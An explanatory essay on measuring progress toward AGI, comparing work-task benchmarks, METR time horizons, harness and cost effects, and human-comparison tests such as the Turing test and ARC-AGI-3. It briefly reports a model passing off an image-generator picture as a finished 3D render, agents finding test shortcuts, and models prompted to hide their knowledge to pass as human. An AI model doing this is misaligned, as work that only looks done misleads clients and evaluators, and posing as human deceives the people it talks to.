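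Pay and working hours are the obvious weights, but they give too little weight to tasks that are quick and low-paid but dangerous to get wrong, such as checking a drug dose. Weighting also changes the result only if success rates are related to the weights. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models succeeded about as often on Remote Labor Index projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or slightly more often, so weighting by hours would not lower the scores much. METR's note mentions a similar result from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test, in which the price of a programming job was not correlated with a model's success rate.

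A test whose designers don't choose weights still weights its tasks implicitly. GDPval has about as many tasks for a small occupation as for a large one. Marcus and Brundage count a legal brief as much as a Nobel-level discovery. Their pass mark is eight out of ten tasks, and three of the ten require prize-winning work, so a system that does the other seven perfectly still fails. That bar is well above weak AGI, and no ordinary person would reach it.

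Two of the ten tasks look easier than they did in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then turned it into a form a computer could check. But the AGI Society points out that these were different systems, and that one system can't necessarily do everything that several can do together. A threshold for AGI should require a single system to do all the tasks.

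### What counts as done

The same model can get very different scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that the model's work equalled or beat the expert's in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the gap must come from the tasks and the way people judge them. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models handle well. Many Remote Labor Index projects need 3D models, animation or sound, which workers have to make with specialist software. The Center for AI Safety notes that using a computer this way is still one of the weakest skills of today's agents.

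Judges for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also answer different questions. In GDPval, a professional from the occupation compares the AI's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls them equally good. The AI can win with a flawed report if the expert's report has worse flaws. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a paying client would accept the whole delivery. A project may include a drawing, a model and several images, and one bad file can lead evaluators to reject all of it.

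In one architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Someone who compared only the pictures might have thought the work was good.

Task length by itself probably explains little of the gap. GDPval tasks took experts about seven hours on average and the freelance projects took at least 25, but within the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for the models.

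Neither score measures the share of human work that AI can do. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

The Remote Labor Index is the better guide to recent progress of the two, because its scores had more room to rise. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety gives the leading model, Claude Fable 5, a score of 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 8.3%. Fable 5's score amounts to 38 successes in 240 projects, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 21%. Its lead over the older models is too large to be chance, but the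 gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects, which could be chance.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so test makers would like to use a model instead. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The researchers adjusted the agent until it matched human judgments of earlier models, then used it to judge two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. The agent ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could show which of two systems was better, but it passed too many projects to show whether either had met a threshold.

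### How often the system must succeed

An assistant with an 80% success rate might always succeed at four fifths of its tasks and always fail at the rest, or it might fail at any task one time in five. The first kind is much easier to work with, because users can learn which tasks not to give it. To tell the two apart, a tester has to run each task several times, which many tests don't do.

Long tasks make reliability more important. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an uncorrected mistake at any step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it corrects none of them, its chance of finishing the job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, and an agent that repaired half its errors would finish about 61% of these jobs.

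METR's time horizon puts reliability into the measure itself. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%.

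METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In the first half of 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview and found a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a figure that Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The model's 80% horizon was four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

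Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. The curve can be used to estimate those horizons roughly. For Mythos Preview, horizons of 16 and four hours imply that *k* is about 1, which would put the 95% horizon at about 50 minutes and the 99% horizon at about ten. These are extrapolations, and a few odd failures on very short tasks could change them a lot, but they show how much shorter the horizon gets when the work has to be dependable.

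The choice of success rate can determine whether a new model shows progress. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If a model had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or a little over an hour and a half for Opus 4.5. The real figure was much lower, so the model must have been failing at some short tasks for reasons other than their length.

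Some published horizons are unreliable because they can't be traced to a measurement. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (September 2026) put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%, without giving a source. Twelve hours is METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Huxiu may have attributed another model's results to Astra, so nobody should quote these figures as Astra's without a METR measurement.

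### How much help, and at what cost

The harness can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that both runs used the same model. With a pass mark of 80%, the model would have failed with the standard harness and passed with the other.

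To give each model a fair chance, the Center for AI Safety runs it in its maker's coding agent, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours a project. A second agent plays a demanding client and sends the work back until it accepts the work or the money runs out. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do at its best. But an employer who wants to know what an office assistant will do for its staff should test the product the staff will have.

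Help from people is harder to spot. OpenAI's September 2026 report covers how often agents succeed at its own researchers' tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If the threshold forbids such help, the success rate on those tasks falls by more than half.

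The rules should also cover cost, since a system can often raise its score by spending more. *Defining AI Agents* reports a research group's complaint that agent tests don't account for differences in cost and harness. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. Fewer than one in six projects was acceptable, so if it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950. The professionals charged about $600 on average. Most projects finished below the cap, so the real cost was lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable ones.

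METR has proposed a measure for this problem called the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets the AI achieves more, and at larger ones the person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300. METR says the human cost was very uncertain. The models also joined when the contest was well advanced and the easy gains had already been made.

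A complete set of rules might look like this invented example. One named version of a system, in the harness its maker sells, must complete at least 80% of 300 tasks drawn at random from the records of 30 occupations, with each task weighted by what clients paid for it. To complete a task, the system must do it on three attempts out of three, with no human help and for no more than the original price, and two professionals who don't know who did the work must both accept every attempt.

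The rules should also say in advance whether the score itself has to reach 80% or the bottom of its uncertainty range does. Suppose every task counted equally and the system passed exactly 240 of the 300. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 84%, so it might well be below 80%. For the bottom of the range to reach 80%, the system would need a score of about 85%.

### Tidy tests and untidy work

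A good test task has clear instructions and an answer that someone can check, but a lot of real work has neither. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, the goal can change partway through, and people may disagree about whether the job was done well.

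METR has openly listed ways its original tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin goes through the list in *Against the METR graph*. A program could score every task, which tends to exclude work that calls for judgment. None of the tasks involved dealing with other agents, and there were few where a single mistake was costly or the model had to use a limited resource carefully. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because a system that can't do tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones, so failing the test is much stronger evidence about office work than passing it.

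Records from inside AI companies show how large the difference can be. Naam calculates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. On METR's test, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours.

Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while a company's own experts may do the same job up to ten times faster. If so, four hours on METR's scale could be as little as 24 minutes on the company's, which is not far from Naam's figures. He also compares the companies' records with projected horizons for newer models and gets gaps of 33 and 41 times, but those horizons are estimated from a general index of AI ability rather than measured in tests.

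Like the tests, the company records show that AI is improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

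Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR began adding longer and more open-ended tasks in the November version. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Training towards the test

A test score stops being informative if developers train the model on the test or on very similar tasks. This can happen without cheating. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Both this method and most tests work best when a computer can check the answers. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on the kinds of tasks that tests contain, and a rising score may exaggerate progress on other tasks.

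Publishing tasks makes the problem worse. OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's tasks for other researchers to use. This helps people check the test, but it also lets any developer practise on those tasks. OpenAI also makes some of the models that GDPval ranks. A test maker can protect a threshold by keeping most tasks secret and replacing them regularly. They can also write new versions of old tasks and check whether the score drops.

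Models can also find shortcuts during a test. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture looked like what the brief asked for but didn't serve its purpose. Someone has to read the records of what the agent did, or at least open all the files.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, because the horizon lies between them. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks hard enough for models to fail. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the 95% range for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The forum commenter tdko says the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours until METR corrected its statistical model.

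Marcus replies that the test had run out only at the 50% success level and still had plenty of room at 80% or 95%. That is a fair point, and it suggests that requiring a higher success rate is an easy way to keep a test useful for longer, though this doesn't help with a model that does nearly every task nearly every time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), notes the difficulty in its full title, which adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

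Harder tasks are expensive to make. Timing a month-long task takes a skilled person a month, and several people have to do it for the figure to be reliable. METR has already had to estimate many of its longest task times. Also, once a system has passed a fixed threshold, the threshold can't measure how much better the next system is.

### Jobs are more than lists of tasks

Nilsson wanted to count jobs, but later tests count tasks because they are much easier to set and mark. A list of tasks leaves out other parts of a job, such as noticing what needs doing, deciding what can wait and dealing with the consequences of last month's decisions.

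Programming shows what can happen when AI speeds up only some tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, which MIT Sloan published in September 2026.

The two figures could both be right. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes about 77% as long as before, so a team can produce 30% more of them. The true share of coding is unknown, and some of the extra activity may have been worth little. Either way, a test of coding tasks would have greatly overstated the gain in finished software.

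An AI agent running a small San Francisco shop by itself lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu. New shops often lose money, so the loss alone proves little. But the agent also fell behind on the rent and approved employees' requests for time off without proper thought, which Huxiu attributes to poor judgment.

Neither failure involved a difficult task. Any current assistant can fill in a payment form or draft a polite reply to someone who wants Friday off. But to pay the rent on time, the agent also has to remember that it is due and keep enough money in the account, and to answer the request sensibly, it has to know who else is working that day. The agent would probably have passed a test that gave it the invoice, the date and the staff rota.

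## How to compare a system with people

A human-comparison test starts from people's abilities rather than a list of work tasks. The tester gives the same items to a system and a sample of people, then ranks the system among them. The ranking depends on who the people are, what training and tools they have, which abilities the items cover, and how the tester combines the scores.

### The Turing test

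The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known comparison in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to seem human. If the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

An easier version of the Turing test has one witness instead of two, so the interrogator must judge whether the witness is human without comparing it directly with a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that after five minutes, interrogators took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA, a program from 1966, 22% of the time. But they recognised real people as human only 67% of the time, which suggests that they had a poor idea of how strangers chat.

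Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this harder version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and software delayed the machine's replies to imitate reading and typing. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and didn't pretend to know much about the world.

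The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

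Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than a pass requires. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its 45% among undergraduates is consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have had some ability to spot it. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators weren't just guessing.

Turing set no pass mark, but he predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that lower standard even without the persona, when interrogators chose correctly 64% of the time.

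### What a pass shows

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they mentioned the witness's writing style most often. The most successful interrogators said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few people tried this.

Interrogators were also more likely to be right when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Superhuman knowledge is therefore a handicap in the Turing test, and the persona prompt helped partly because it included instructions to hide such knowledge. Interrogators would soon recognize a full AGI as a machine if it answered every question honestly and well. A system with no lasting memory can pass, because a five-minute chat doesn't require one.

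Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. A pass shows that a model can stand in for a person in a short conversation, which matters for fraud and for jobs that are mostly such conversations. It doesn't show how the model compares with people at mathematics, planning or learning.

The choice of people affected the result of Jones and Bergen's Turing test. Undergraduates were better than Prolific workers at spotting the machine, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer conversations, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers could make the test harder to pass.

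### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure a system's abilities directly. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many kinds of tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

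Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
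| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story and consistently applying a user's corrections over time. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for these two models, so the 57% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

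GPT-5's score of 57% is a total of points from a list of tasks, and a different choice of tasks or weights would change it. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults, or that it can do 57% of what an adult can do. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing AGI benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved a famous conjecture could not score higher in it. This limit suits a test for important gaps in a system's abilities, but the score can't show how far a system exceeds people where it is strong.

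Factor analysis finds the abilities in which people differ, so it has trouble detecting an ability that nearly all adults have equally. This is a limitation when assessing a machine, which might lack such an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by including common sense, with questions such as what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete.

### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

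An average score can hide a missing ability. A system that scores 90 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth averages 81, even if the tenth is memory or reasoning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so a score should fall sharply when an ability is missing.

Fourati uses a family of averages known as the generalized mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

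((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the *n* scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more. As *p* becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score.

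The next table keeps nine abilities at 90 and changes the tenth.

| Tenth ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| 30 | 84 | 81 | 75 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The geometric mean is 0 in the first row because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is 0. It jumps to 72 when the weak ability improves by only 10 points. It rises sharply with the first few points and much less after that. The gap barely affects the ordinary average.

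Fourati averages the scores across values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24. A single missing ability lowers the score sharply, because negative values of *p* give almost no credit to a system that lacks one. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score below 40.

Some of Fourati's figures also depend on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean 0. Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. Replacing the zero with one point out of 100 would give about 39, so we can learn very little about GPT-5 from the 16.

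Fourati supports the stricter measure by pointing out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, and that poor working memory can limit reasoning. But a pattern in people doesn't show that a machine's abilities depend on one another in the same way. How much a gap matters also depends on the work. A system that can't store new memories would be a poor shop manager, but it could still translate a paragraph well.

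The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system has reached AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a system needs full marks in all ten abilities, and every version of the mean is then 100. The dispute is about how to describe systems that fall short, and the ten separate scores are more useful for that than any single number.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose reporting a profile instead of a total. Their list has eight basic faculties:

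- perception;
- generation, such as producing speech, text or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list of ten, and each combines several of the others. The detailed list under memory includes remembering to do something at the right moment, which the shop agent seemed unable to do when it fell behind on the rent.

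Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and range from easy to very hard for people. Testers should keep them secret, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results.

A large sample of people would then do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults who have completed upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They chose this level because many real tasks require knowledge that people learn at school.

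For each faculty, the system's score is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything on the list.

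The median profile is harder to meet than it sounds, because most people are below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If scores in the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The scores are related, so the true share is higher, but still a minority. The rule is useful for finding a system without important gaps, as long as nobody describes it as the level of an average person.

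Estimating the 99th percentile of human performance requires a large sample. With 100 people, the estimate depends on the best one or two, and even with 1,000 it depends on about ten. Samples of these sizes are also unlikely to include a great physicist or composer. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system could reach the 99th percentile without covering the full range of human ability, so reaching it would not establish full AGI.

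Their paper illustrates the profiles with three invented systems and gives no results for real ones. A full test would also need new material, because they found large gaps in existing benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Testing a representative sample of adults on all ten faculties would be a major project in itself.

Tools complicate the comparison. A test of historical knowledge doesn't measure a system's memory if the system can search the internet, but without the search tool, the tester is no longer testing the product people use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. They would also test real work separately, since a good cognitive profile doesn't guarantee good results in a particular job.

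### Which people set the bar

Most published human baselines come from much smaller or less representative groups than Burnell and colleagues want. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual games and puzzles, uses three human baselines. For one set of games, the baseline is first-time players from the general public. For another, it is the median score of people recruited through Prolific in a study of 106 participants. For a set of visual puzzles, it is the accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

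All three are reasonable choices, but "human level" means something different in each. A model that beats the median Prolific worker might not beat a graduate. Motivation matters too, since someone who gives up after two minutes may be bored rather than incapable. A useful report therefore includes how the researchers found the participants, what they paid them, how much time they gave them and whether the participants could practise.

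### How ARC-AGI-3 measures people

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a good example because the ARC Prize Foundation, which made it, has published its scoring rules and much of its data on human players. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games played on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

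The score measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to complete a level on first meeting it. If the human baseline is *h* moves and the system takes *a* moves, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Suppose the baseline is ten moves. A system that takes 20 moves scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, because a player can sometimes finish the first level by luck.

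Counting moves penalises a system that tries everything until something works. But it leaves out thinking time, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score. It also leaves out what a model learned in training and what a person learned growing up. It therefore measures only how well a player learns from experience within a game.

The researchers tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and the researchers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The bonus was for finishing games, not for using few moves, so people could probably have used fewer moves if they had tried.

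ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize later switched to the median player because one lucky choice could give a person an unusually low count. But the median covers only players who completed the level. In a forum comment, momom2 objects that this choice makes people look better than they are, and calls it close to "p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis for the result it gives.

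The data support part of this objection. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two people solved each one. In the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. The public games are also easier than the secret ones. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on them.

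A score of 100% therefore means doing as well as a typical successful player on every level of every game, which is much better than the average participant did. But the baseline is a median, so momom2 goes too far in describing the test as close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human. ARC Prize's main claim also still holds. Some ordinary people solved every game without training, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

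### What the harness does to the comparison

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's headline scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning. These scores come from different settings for how hard the model should think, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results at equal settings. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At a low setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

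With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, like a player who forgets everything after each move except what is on a notepad. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long for the model's working space.

OpenAI found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings to those it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

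The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a sceptical reading of Astra's result. The harness clearly made a large difference, but it can't explain the score alone. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and reached only 38.3% on easier games, so most of Astra's lead over it must come from the model.

Which harness is better depends on what the tester wants to compare. ARC Prize's standard harness treats models from different companies alike, and its designers think a future AGI should be able to cope with it. For comparing a model with people, the harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning seems fairer, because human players also remembered their earlier thoughts. This harness contains no instructions about the games, and OpenAI's customers can use the same features for other work.

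When a harness is designed around the test, the score measures the designers' intelligence as well as the model's, so *ARC-AGI-3* excludes such harnesses from its official ranking. The paper describes one, built at Duke University, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had built in a strategy that suited some games and not others.

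ARC Prize also tried Astra in a setup where it could write and run programs. The model built its own tools, including one for finding routes through a maze and another for predicting how guards would move. ARC Prize warns against comparing this result directly with the human results, because the people could not run code and had no scratch pad.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at its highest setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. If OpenAI's estimate for the average tester is roughly right, Astra may have beaten that person even with the standard harness, since it scored 62.7% on harder games. But people were much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus any bonus.

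Keeping a test secret only partly protects against training for it. When the researchers tested Gemini 3 on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly used the test's number code for colours, although nobody had told it the code. They infer that similar puzzles were well represented in its training. This is one reason they made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

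ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and they cover a narrow part of what Burnell and colleagues would test. A system could master all 135 games and still be unable to follow a conversation between three people.

### Legg's search for a failure

A fixed set of test items always leaves most human abilities untested. Shane Legg proposes having teams spend months looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they find one, the system is not yet a minimal AGI. If they find none, Legg would accept that it is.

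Developers can't easily train a system for this test because they don't know what the teams will try. The test is also more demanding than random sampling. Suppose a system fails at one kind of task in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would probably miss that failure, but a team that suspected a weakness in judging distances, for example, could test for it directly.

The teams would still need to test people, because they might assume that anyone could solve a puzzle the system fails when half of adults fail it too. Before the search starts, they also have to agree what "typically" means, for example whether 60% of adults must be able to do a task or 95%.

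An individual person would probably fail Legg's test. If 90% of adults could do each of 100 unrelated tasks, only about one adult in 38,000 could do them all. Real abilities are related, so more people would pass, but months of searching for failures could cover far more than 100 tasks. A fairer rule would put some people through the same search and compare how many failures the teams find in them and in the system. Without that comparison, Legg's test shows whether a system fails any task that people can typically do, which is a stricter standard than being as capable as a typical person.

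The result also depends on how hard people search for failures. Three researchers who find none in a month provide much weaker evidence than 300 who find none in six months. A report of such a search should therefore give the size and expertise of the teams, how long they had, and every failure they found.

### Whether "human level" has a fixed meaning

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that matching human performance would not show that a system is general, even if we could agree on a human baseline despite the differences between people. People are good at the tasks their surroundings prepared them for and bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic, that are trivial for a machine. In his view, "human-level" compares a system with a social group and can't define a general ability.

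He also argues that a small change in the mix of tasks can overturn a claim of AGI. Suppose, for example, that a system scores 90 on written tasks and 30 on visual ones, while the median person scores 75 on both. The system averages 78 and beats the median person if 20% of the test is visual, but averages 72 and falls short if 30% is visual.

This is a problem for a single overall score. A profile that reports written and visual results separately avoids much of it, because neither result depends on the mix of the two. Majumdar recommends stating the tasks, their distribution, the measure of success and the resources allowed. A well-run human comparison already does this, so his argument is a much stronger objection to the unqualified phrase "human-level AI" than to the tests.

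Genewein and colleagues reply to the general worry by treating intelligence as a continuum. They refer to the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance across every task a computer could set, with more weight on simpler tasks. They don't try to calculate it, but they argue that AGI and superintelligence would be so far apart on such a scale that we don't need to mark exactly where either begins. That is enough for discussing long-run progress, but it doesn't help in judging a system close to the human median.

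They also accept that the human baseline changes. People with better education and technology can do more, and in the extreme case they could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for help. To prevent this, they fix the baseline for AGI at roughly what the median person can do today. For superintelligence, they compare the system with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years with 2010 technology.

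A test that compares a system with people should also specify which tools the people may use. If the people in a 2026 study may use ChatGPT, they will set a very different standard from people who can't use their phones, and the researchers could truthfully call either standard "human level".

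## Which kind of test judges progress better

An AI system can pass one kind of test and fail the other with the same results. Suppose a system and 50 accountants attempt the same 40 tasks. The system completes 30 and the median accountant completes 28. The system ranks above the median accountant, but its 75% completion rate would miss a threshold of 80%. Which result matters more depends on what someone wants to use the system for.

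### Six criteria

Task-based thresholds are better at predicting how useful a system will be at work, because their tasks can be drawn from that work. Burnell and colleagues, who designed the ten-faculty comparison with people, agree that it can't replace trying a system on the jobs it will do. One reason is that the comparison leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections. A system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, and a work test can account for this by setting a deadline. But a work test predicts usefulness only for similar work, as GPT-5.5's very different scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index showed.

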